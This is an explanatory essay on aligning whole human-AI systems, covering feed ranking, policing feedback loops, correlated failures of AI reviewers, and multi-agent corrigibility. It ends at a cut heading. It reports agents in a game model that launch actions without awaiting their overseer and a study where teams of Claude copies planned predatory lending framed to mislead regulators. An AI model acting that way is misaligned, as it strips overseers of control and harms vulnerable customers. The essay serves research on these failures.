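# Evaluating and Aligning Whole Human-AI Systems Rather Than Single Models

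## What is a human-AI system, and when is it aligned?

A human-AI system is an AI model together with whatever turns its output into a result: the software around it, the people who use it, the company that runs it, and the rules and incentives they work under. Most research on AI alignment examines whether the model behaves as it should. A smaller body of work examines whether the whole system does, on the suspicion that a model can pass every test by itself and still be part of a system that treats people badly.

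One example is the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter), where an algorithm estimates how likely a user is to read, repost or answer each post and ranks the most likely ones near the top. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users on a standard psychological scale of 19 values and compared each user's "For You" feed with their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article about the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that people engage more with what they disagree with, and that the platform counts an angry reply as interest.

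An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), points to the same conclusion. It compared Twitter's ranking with reverse-chronological order and found that the ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. This is evidence of harm to how users reported feeling, but not of a change in how they vote or treat each other, which the audit did not measure.

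X has since changed the feed. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the component that predicts replies was the largest source of "ragebait". The company had boosted that component's predictions 15-fold for posts by friends, which Bier said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter saw no such reduction in their own feed, though one person's feed is weak evidence.

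Where the fault lies depends on the level one examines. The model, here the reply predictor, may have no fault, since its job is to predict replies, including angry ones. The product consists of the model, the formula that turns its predictions into a ranking, the screen and the buttons. Bier's fix changed the product by altering how much a predicted reply counts, and did not need a better predictor. Above the product is the organisation, the people at X who took engagement as their measure of interest, in Epstein's view because it is easy to measure. The organisation operates in a market, where a platform that gave up engagement might plausibly lose users and advertising to one that did not, though these studies do not test this. The state sets the rules for platforms, or fails to, and its voters get part of their news from those platforms. The *combined system* is the deployed whole under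 study, at whichever level.

Much of the current debate concerns large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. Developers then train them to follow a *behaviour specification*, a published account of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. An *evaluation* is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring what the model does. An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. An *AI organisation* is a group of agents with different roles and a common goal.

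*"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the phrase "aligned model" a type error, meaning that it applies a property to the wrong kind of thing. A bare language model only produces the next fragment of text, and its effects in the world depend on what people build from it, such as a chatbot or an agent running in a loop with internet access. Calling the phrase a type error is too strict, since evaluators can compare a model's answers in plain conversation with its specification. But the result does not automatically apply to a chatbot or agent built from the model.

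### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a *socio-technical system*, in which people, machines, rules and incentives together produce an outcome that none of them produces alone, comes from research in British coal mines after the Second World War. Mechanisation had broken most miners' work into single tasks under close supervision, and absenteeism in the newly nationalised industry averaged 20%. In 1949, researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London learned of a seam in South Yorkshire where the men instead worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. The men had modelled these groups on earlier ones that mined by hand, but their own work was more mechanised.

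*The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981), a first-hand history, reports the cleanest comparison, which comes from a later study in Durham. Two coalfaces had the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce, but the men organised the work differently. The face with self-managing groups of 40 to 50 men produced 25% more coal at lower cost, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. Trist was an advocate of the method and this is a single comparison, so the exact figures deserve caution. The National Coal Board did not dispute them, but it had other priorities and let the matter drop. The comparison matters because the machines were the same, so nobody could have identified the better face by inspecting them. Trist wanted such studies of work groups, whole organisations, and society-wide systems such as an industry or the media.

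Safety engineers came to a similar view by studying accidents. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes how the Mars Polar Lander crashed even though no part failed. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early. The designers had not thought through how the legs and software would interact, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of systems and that engineers have to control it at the system level.

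Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made the corresponding argument about machine learning in the courts. Many American courts use risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing. A scoring tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below a certain percentage if the court uses specified thresholds. But the score goes to a judge, who may follow it, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others. The judge's habits shift the effective threshold, so the guarantee no longer holds. Selbst and colleagues call this a “framing trap”, the failure to model the entire system that is meant to be fair. They also hold that fairness belongs to institutions like criminal justice, and that it is a category error to ascribe it to a tool apart from them.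 This stronger claim is harder to accept, because comparing two risk scores' error rates across groups gives a court information it needs, even if it cannot settle whether the court is fair.

A year later, three researchers at the RAND Corporation called for value alignment to be applied to whole systems. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue that even perfect components do not guarantee a perfect system, and propose starting with a map of the decisions in an institution. For criminal justice, the map runs from pretrial detention through sentencing and treatment to parole, with algorithms in use at each point. Their main example is a tool that flagged high-risk cases for child-welfare workers. It was more accurate than the existing practice, yet the workers overrode it more often than its record justified, for reasons still unclear when its developers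 published. The overrides lost some of the tool's benefit, though this is not quite a case of harm. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on whole systems is a hard change of habit, since research programmes that start from such maps, including their own, often go back to using them to pick out individual algorithms to audit.

### Two meanings of “aligned”

People who argue over whether an AI is aligned often mean different things by "aligned". In one sense, an AI is aligned if it matches a target set in advance, such as an objective, an instruction or a specification. In the other, it is aligned if its use turns out well for the people it affects. As far as anyone has shown, X's reply predictor was aligned in the first sense, while the feed it drove was misaligned in the second.

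*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the research literature by what has to match what. Research on "task reliability" tries to make a model's measurable behaviour match its developer's intentions. Research on "social judiciousness" looks at AI deployed in a real setting, which should not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Research on "takeover avoidance" is concerned with the goals of possible future systems more capable than people, and with keeping those systems under human control. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender that maximises clicks as its designers intended may still count as misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness.

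These three approaches have different goals. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is clearly better for anyone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about AI takeover may object to it because it is more competent, unless it comes with specific countermeasures.

*Model-level alignment* is how closely a single model's behaviour, tested alone, matches a stated target, such as its developer's specification. *System-level alignment* is how closely the outcomes of a combined human-AI system match what the people affected by it want or have agreed to.

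Under these definitions, a bad outcome is weak evidence against the model. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. A part fails only when it does not meet a requirement, and safety may depend on more than any one part's requirements cover. To blame a model, we therefore need to know its target and what it did, and have some reason to think that a model that kept to the target would have avoided the harm. Good outcomes are equally weak evidence in the model's favour. Leveson notes that human operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring their procedures.

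We also can't tell from an outcome what anyone intended. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a gym chain whose managers set targets for shorter customer-service calls and fewer cancellations. Staff try out changes to the telephone menu and keep whatever improves the numbers. Eventually, customers can hardly find the way to cancel, though nobody decided to trap them. The post's author replied that companies often build such traps on purpose. That's true, but a customer can't tell from the menu whether the trap was deliberate.

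A developer could abuse this by writing a specification with very few requirements and then blaming every harm on users or the market. The model would count as perfectly aligned because, as Leveson points out, there can be no failure where there are no requirements. A specification that requires the model to weigh harm to third parties makes this harder, because some bad outcomes then breach the specification. Whether the specification is a decent one is still a separate question from whether the model meets it.

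### Aligned with whom?

System-level alignment is defined in terms of "the people affected", who seldom all want the same thing. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, called for alignment with society and not only with a single operator. The most systematic recent treatment is by LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, who borrows the principal-agent problem from economics. In that problem, a principal, such as a firm's owner, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager, who may want other things and usually knows more about the work. LaCroix treats people as the principal and an AI system as the agent, and finds three axes along which the arrangement can go wrong.

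The *objectives* axis concerns how well the system's formal target captures the real goal. Predictive policing is supposed to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the models on past arrests. Arrests reflect where the police have been, so more patrols in a district produce more arrests there, and the model then assigns more patrols to it. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output changes the data it later responds to.

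The *information* axis concerns what the principals can see and check. Economists distinguish cases where no outsider can verify whether the agent did the job (non-verifiability), where the principal cannot watch the agent at work (moral hazard), and where the principal does not know the agent's abilities before assigning the task (adverse selection). LaCroix finds a counterpart of each in AI, with the opacity of large neural networks corresponding to adverse selection. Even a perfectly specified objective does not protect against these problems.

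The *principals* axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix divides people into "shareholders" (used broadly for developers, companies, regulators and users) and "stakeholders" (everyone the system affects). The two groups overlap, but the worst cases arise where they differ, as when an algorithm makes money for a company at the public's expense.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another, as X's feed shows. The platform treated replies as a sign of interest, which is a fault of objectives, and could not tell approval from anger, which is a fault of information. Even if engineers fixed both, the feed could serve each reader faithfully and still be bad for the public. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which users chose the values a language model used to re-rank their feeds. The new order had no correlation with the engagement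 order, so the choice of target evidently matters a great deal. But Epstein warns that a feed built on each reader's stated values could merely echo that reader's tastes, and Milli and colleagues saw a similar risk of echo chambers when they explored ranking by stated preferences. Even a single reader wants several things. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) weighed trustworthiness against relevance, and judged the balance of the whole feed more than single posts.

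LaCroix offers the structural conjecture, without proof, that the difficulty will grow as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the easy case because it has a narrow target and few people whose interests conflict over it. LaCroix thinks that complete alignment of a general-purpose system, for everybody at once, is an incoherent idea, and that the useful question is whether the system is “aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost”, which institutions have to keep answering.

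Even if alignment is relative, a system can still be aligned with a divided public, because people who disagree about outcomes can agree on a procedure, such as a vote or a right of appeal. LaCroix also assumes that an AI agent has only the values its makers program into it. Researchers in the takeover-avoidance camp would dispute this, because they think a system may end up with goals that differ from those its developers specified. LaCroix treats this as an information problem, but if those researchers are right, it is at least as much a conflict of interest.

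### What researchers work on

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) surveys alignment research in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Filtering 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 by keyword and topic left 790 papers. After annotators read their titles and abstracts, 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment of text models remained. The largest group, with 75 papers, covers learning from human preferences and optimising for them. Another 66 papers cover values, morals and culture, 45 cover bias and fairness, and 32 cover safety, mostly resistance to harmful requests. The rest cover personalisation, transfer between languages, and factual reliability.

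The annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, and their most common label was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska found that papers often name "values" or "safety" without specifying whose, leave the relevant population vague, and seldom justify their design choices theoretically. They found comparatively little work on whether models fit the values and morals of whole populations. They recommend stating what is to be aligned, to what, and for whom.

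The categories also leave out companies, markets and public institutions. Dönmez and Falenska define sociotechnical alignment as the social desirability of AI *behaviour*, so even research under this name mostly studies the model, and the standard it must meet comes from society. This gap is partly due to where they looked, because economists and safety engineers publish elsewhere, and Dönmez and Falenska caution that other communities may set different priorities. But *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, also points to a gap. It covers attempts to align human-AI interactions, institutions, and economic or cultural systems in their own right, including full-stack alignment, which would align institutions along with models. The entry estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on all of this.

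## Why can well-behaved parts make a badly behaved whole?

A property *composes* if a whole has it whenever all of its parts have it. Being made of steel composes, because steel parts make a steel machine. Weighing less than a kilogram does not, because two 600-gram parts make a 1.2-kilogram whole. A company that tests AI models one at a time and then deploys them together is assuming that safety composes. The Mars lander that crashed even though every part worked is a reason to doubt that safety composes in machinery, and several recent papers try to show that it doesn't compose in AI agents either.

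### Two agents that are safe only apart

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the simplest proof. It describes an AI system by its *capabilities*, the things it can do or find out, and by rules for how some capabilities lead to others. Each rule requires one or more capabilities and produces others only when all the required ones are present. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, an arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points at once, so it can represent a rule that requires several capabilities together.

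A system's *closure* is the set of all capabilities it can reach. One finds it by starting with the capabilities the system has, applying every rule whose requirements are met, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. A system counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

Spera's smallest case proves that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. It has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which only *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ cannot apply the rule, so its closure is just *u*₁ and it is safe. An agent with only *u*₂ is safe for the same reason. Together the agents have both capabilities, so the rule applies and they reach *f*.

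Suppose a company runs an anonymous staff survey. One AI agent summarises the responses, each of which includes the respondent's department and the year they joined. Another agent answers questions about the staff directory, which lists the same two facts next to each name. Neither agent has access to the other's data, so each would pass a privacy test by itself. But if they can exchange information, and only one person in accounts joined in 2019, they can work out what that person wrote.

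The "and" in the rule is essential. If every rule required only one capability, each capability the pair reached would follow, step by step, from a single starting capability, and the agent that started with it could have reached the same result alone. In such systems, combining safe agents does produce a safe whole.

Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot repair the failure is too strong. If the company denied every agent access to individual survey responses, no team of agents could identify the complainer. In general, a developer can make every possible team safe by banning one capability from each dangerous combination. However, the company would lose useful summaries, and a developer needs a map of the whole system to know what to ban. With such a map, the developer could also check a team directly by pooling its members' capabilities and computing the closure, which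 is fast.

The theorem does not establish how often harmless agents combine into a dangerous team. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. But most of those steps may be as harmless as the paper's own example, issuing a travel itinerary, which needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking.

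The model also assumes that the agents pool everything they have and that every rule that can apply does apply. It leaves out agents that notice what is going on and refuse, so its theorem is more about access rights than about behaviour. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions can give someone more access than intended.

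### Six kinds of failure in finance

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a paper from the bank Santander's AI lab, distinguishes six ways in which components that pass their own checks can still produce a result that breaks the rules (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026).

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Properties of the parts do not add up to the property the whole should have | Every loan decision follows procedure, but one group gets far fewer loans |
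| Interaction-induced | Agents respond strategically to one another | Pricing agents end up colluding |
| Shared environment | Agents react to the same signal without coordinating | Many agents place the same bet at once |
| Cross-agent information | Shared memory or messages carry information to the wrong place | Agents match survey answers to names |
| Control-plane | Valid permissions form a chain that nobody authorised | An agent delegates a step that it may not take itself |
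| Accountability | No component or owner can answer for the joint result | A customer is refused and no team can explain why |

Their lending demonstration concerns two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. Members of one group have thin credit files, so a lender's estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

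Here λ measures how cautious the component is, and anyone who scores above a cut-off gets the loan. The component always passes the local check, which is that two applicants with the same score in the same circumstances get the same decision. But the paper's simulation starts with λ at 0.3 and uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65. With those values, two applicants with the same true value of 0.5 score 0.41 and 0.305 on average, and at those scores a cut-off of 0.35 would approve the first and reject the second.

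The simulation had 200 such components, which grew more cautious over 400 rounds in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05, the maximum the rules allowed, to 0.41, though no component failed a check. When a monitor tracked the overall gap and restricted components once that gap passed the limit, it stayed at about 0.052.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are careful about what this is worth. Their components are formulas and not language models, they do not expect the size of the effect to carry over to real lending, and their monitor sees the gap perfectly and at no cost to the business. The growing caution is also an input. The components' λ rises by a random amount averaging 0.012 a round, so a widening gap is more or less built in.

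A more basic difficulty is that the gap does not require many components. A single lender using this formula would pass the same check and still turn down more people with thin files. The mistake is checking for consistency when the concern is disparity, and testing that one lender for disparity would reveal the problem. This is worth warning banks about, but it is not a failure of composition in the strict sense, where every part has the property that matters and the whole lacks it.

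### Reviewers who miss the same things

Developers often use one AI model to check another, and expect several checkers to catch more violations than a single checker would. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of rule violations, and any one of them can block a violation by objecting. If their misses are independent, the chance that a violation gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 8 points of each reviewer's 10% miss rate come from a shared blind spot, such as violations in a language that none of them reads well. All three miss those violations. The other 2 points are independent and add almost nothing, so about 8% of violations get through, or 800 in 10,000. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would miss those 800 too, although it would cut the number getting through from ten to one if all misses were independent.

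*Correlated failures* are failures that tend to occur together. Testing three reviewers one by one cannot reveal the correlation, because each reviewer misses 10% of problems whether or not their failures are correlated. The three together are still no worse than any one of them. The danger is that someone multiplies the individual rates, gets 0.1%, and drops other safeguards as a result.

For two reviewers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation:

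both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The *p*s are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. For any two of the reviewers with the blind spot, ρ is about 0.78. Correlations measured in practice are much lower. When Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, the average correlations ranged from about 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the method and the pairing. With ρ at 0.3, two reviewers who each miss 10% would both miss 3.7%, against 1% if their errors were independent. The blind-spot example therefore exaggerates the problem, but assuming independence would still understate the joint miss rate by a factor of almost four, which is a large error in a safety calculation.

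Combining models from different families helps less than one would hope. In one of the paper's comparisons, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different way of reading the same activity it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, the joint miss rate depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, and a more independent partner may also be less accurate, which offsets the benefit of its independence.

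Using better models may not make their errors more independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of the overlap may only reflect questions with one very tempting wrong answer. But even on those questions, a reviewer that picks the same wrong answer as the model it reviews cannot catch the error.

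Adding judges to a panel soon adds little if their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula for the number of independent votes equivalent to *k* votes with average correlation ρ is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). It gives 2.2 for these nine judges, and only about 2.6 for an unlimited number with the same correlation.

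A panel that decides by majority can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify it.

### A feedback loop in policing

A feedback loop can go wrong with a single model, whereas correlated failure requires several similar parts. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out the mathematics of LaCroix's example, predictive policing, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

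Their simplest city has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day has the same steps:

1. The program draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the program adds a ball of that colour.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it is.

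The officer is fair and finds crime in each district at its true rate, for example on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The stated goal is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime, so A should get 10/21 of the visits, or about 48%.

Suppose the urn starts half red. Half the visits go to A, but visits to B turn up slightly more crime, so only 48% of the new balls are red and the red share starts to fall. It falls past 48%, which would be the right answer, because at that point A gets only 48% of the visits, each still slightly less productive than a visit to B, and only 45% of the new balls are red. Whatever the mixture in the urn, red balls make up a smaller share of the new balls than of the old ones, so the red share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

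If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the share doesn't tend to move in either direction, and where it settles depends on early luck and the initial records. If the process starts with one ball of each colour, every final split between the districts is equally likely.

The paper also runs the urn model on data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use to represent true crime. Of two districts, the one that should have received 57% of the patrols ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback loop, because residents call the police regardless of where the patrols are, but the patrols were still split incorrectly.

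The repair is to discard some of the crimes the officer finds, and a larger share in the district the officer visits more. If 90% of patrols go to A, the filter discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. New balls then arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues tried this on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities used, and its predictions began to fluctuate around the correct split. They filtered PredPol's input without changing the program. This is good evidence that the fault lay in the connection between the program and the police records, though a critic could reply that a better program would have done the filtering itself.

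The analysis and the repair both depend on recorded crime reflecting actual crime wherever the police go or residents call. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that it doesn't, and warn that the repair might then fail.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a reason an agent might do this willingly. Suppose the agent wants what its human overseer wants but isn't sure whether an action would help or harm. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the overseer to decide. An overseer who knows the answer will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so by waiting the agent gets the benefits without the harms.

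Real overseers make mistakes, which makes deferring to them less attractive. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate when an agent will still prefer to defer. Suppose the agent's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the overseer is. The agent prefers to defer as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). It therefore defers while it is unsure enough of the action's value, and stops when it is confident or considers the overseer too erratic. If σ and β are both 1, the agent prefers to defer when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

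They then add a second agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each managed by one agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without the manager's approval, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and the joint profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Everyone receives the same actual profit, so the agents have no conflict of interest. They disagree only about the facts, since each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other's −0.48.

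The table shows the profit that each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With agent 2 switched off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same when agent 1 is off, so each is corrigible when tested alone.

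When both agents are switched on, agent 1 does better by acting whether agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39) or acts (−0.10 against −0.18). This is because waiting lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). Both launching is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither agent would want to change on its own. Yet by their own estimates, both agents would have been better off if both had waited.

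The margins are thin, with 0.48 very close to the limit of 0.5, so the example shows only that collective failure is possible. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility does compose when the joint profit is the sum of the two separate profits. In that case, the other agent's campaign adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't change how they compare.

This good case is fragile. Suppose the two campaigns earn an extra 0.15 when they run together, and agent 1 expects 0.4 from its own. Launching while the other campaign is running then adds 0.55, which is over the limit, so agent 1 stops deferring. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure for many other ways of combining profits. They call it the norm, but that is within a model that has a single overseer and two agents that move simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. Letting the agents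 communicate might well help.

The result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the agents believed about each other's campaigns. Rivalry can also lead agents to act when both would do better by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues considered two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each system got 6 points, its best result, if both waited for approval, and 3 if both acted. But a system that waited while the other acted got only 2, so both acting was an equilibrium too. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier studied a version with an attacking and a defending agent.

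### Does alignment have to be shown again at every level?

Generalizing from cases like these, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that a model's alignment can justify deploying it only if that alignment holds when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If researchers need a separate notion of alignment for groups, then it has not held. The same problem arises when the group interacts with customers, companies and governments, so alignment "has to be re-established at each level of organization".

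Besides the policing loop, Großmann describes a small group of hackers who would normally give up when faced with unfamiliar software. A model explains how the software is built, interprets some logs and adapts some existing code. Each request is acceptable by itself, but together the answers make the attack feasible. Großmann also cites experiments in which teams of AI agents behaved worse than single agents, but concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the teams might have behaved badly because their members were flawed.

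The argument is sound. One counterexample is enough to show that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, and there are now several. But aligned parts could still usually produce an aligned whole, and neither Großmann's argument nor the theorems show in which systems they do.

A defender of model-level alignment might argue that a model that does harm as part of a team was never aligned, because a truly aligned model would consider its effects on the whole. If "aligned" means producing good outcomes, this is true by definition, but nobody can tell in advance which models are aligned. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Whether that system was aligned would depend on consequences that are still unfolding.

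If behaving well means matching a set target, the developer can sometimes solve the problem by including effects on the whole in that target. A policing program that allowed for its own influence on the records would avoid the feedback loop. But the survey agent can protect the complainer only if it has information about the directory, and a reviewer cannot allow for a blind spot it hasn't detected. The advertising agents are the hardest case for this solution because their target already includes effects on the whole. Each aims for the highest joint profit and takes the other's campaign into account, which is why it overrides the manager.

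A stronger reply is that, under stated assumptions, safe parts can be guaranteed to make a safe whole. This holds for Spera's systems if every rule needs only one capability, and for corrigibility if profits simply add together. Another approach is to make agents defer whether or not they gain from it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience and limits on impact strictly above any task reward, so no reward can outweigh them. The paper proves that the guarantee extends to agents that create further agents. Even when learning and planning are slightly imperfect, the probability of a violation stays below a calculable bound. When designing whole teams, engineers can also write contracts that state what each component assumes and guarantees.

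Großmann replies to such proposals that a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world behind it, and that we can't assume an accurate model of an open society. That is a good objection to guarantees about society, but a weaker one in closed settings. In the company with the survey, the model only needs to cover which agent can read what, and the IT department has that list. Nobody has such a list for a market or an electorate. Even in the company, the pair of agents still needs checking, as Großmann holds, but the check may only be whether the information one can read can be combined with what the other can read.

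## Do aligned models stay aligned when they work as a team?

A company can't learn from theorems about formulas and idealised agents whether its own team of language models will misbehave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Claude model with AI organisations made up of copies of it on the same tasks. The organisations usually did more to increase the client's profits, but they followed the behaviour specification that Anthropic trains Claude to follow less closely than the single model did.

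### One consultant against a firm of copies

Ten of the 12 tasks are consulting jobs in which a client asks for a business strategy. Shen and colleagues based each job on conduct that had led to enforcement action in the United States. In one, a regional bank wants to raise its consumer lending profits by 25% within 18 months. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and members of certain minorities, who refinance, extend their loans and pay late fees. This job is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

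In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns email the colleagues on their contact lists, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and simulates a discussion among them before writing. Without that list, any difference between the two might come from the role-play rather than the teamwork.

AI judges gave each proposal two scores from 1 to 7, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. The business score is based on a consulting competition's criteria, such as whether the advice is specific and how much money it would make. The ethics score is based on Claude's constitution and covers issues such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy. Shen and colleagues treat the ethics score as a measure of adherence to the constitution and do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

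The other two tasks are software jobs. A project manager splits the job into parts, coding agents write them, and another coder must approve each part. In one task, the team writes a program that picks 50 news articles from a collection that includes known fake news. The researchers made up the view counts and gave fake articles higher ones on average, so a program that selects articles by views will recommend fake news. In the other, the program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could score both tasks without a judge by running the finished program on new data and counting the fake articles or missed sepsis cases.

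With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average, in both settings. The gap was especially wide for the bank. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested ways to improve customers' financial health. The organisation planned to seek customers in areas where households earn under $45,000, sell them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and prepare documents presenting this to regulators as wider access to credit. Some other organisations found proposals with high ethics scores and middling business scores, which a decent client might prefer to a refusal.

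Across the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the seven-point ethics scale. Some of that lead came from refusals, which get a top ethics score and were more common among single agents. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, including proposals that abandoned the client's request, single agents still led by 2.27 points, about 78% of the original gap. On a request to grow a social media company, for example, single agents that did the job scored 6.53 and organisations scored 3.41.

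The AI judges might also have been rewarding careful wording. To check, the researchers hired people online to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system wrote each one. On the rescaled measure, people gave single agents a mean of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the AI judges gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed. The correlation between human and AI scores was 0.57, which is high enough to trust the judges' averages but not their score for a particular proposal.

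These tasks are artificial, and the researchers chose them because profit conflicts with the specification. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary teams misbehave. Shen and colleagues have also narrowed their claim. An earlier workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the effect "across all settings" in its abstract. The later title replaces "are" with "can be", and the paper claims only that realistic cases of this kind exist.

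### How the ethical constraint gets lost

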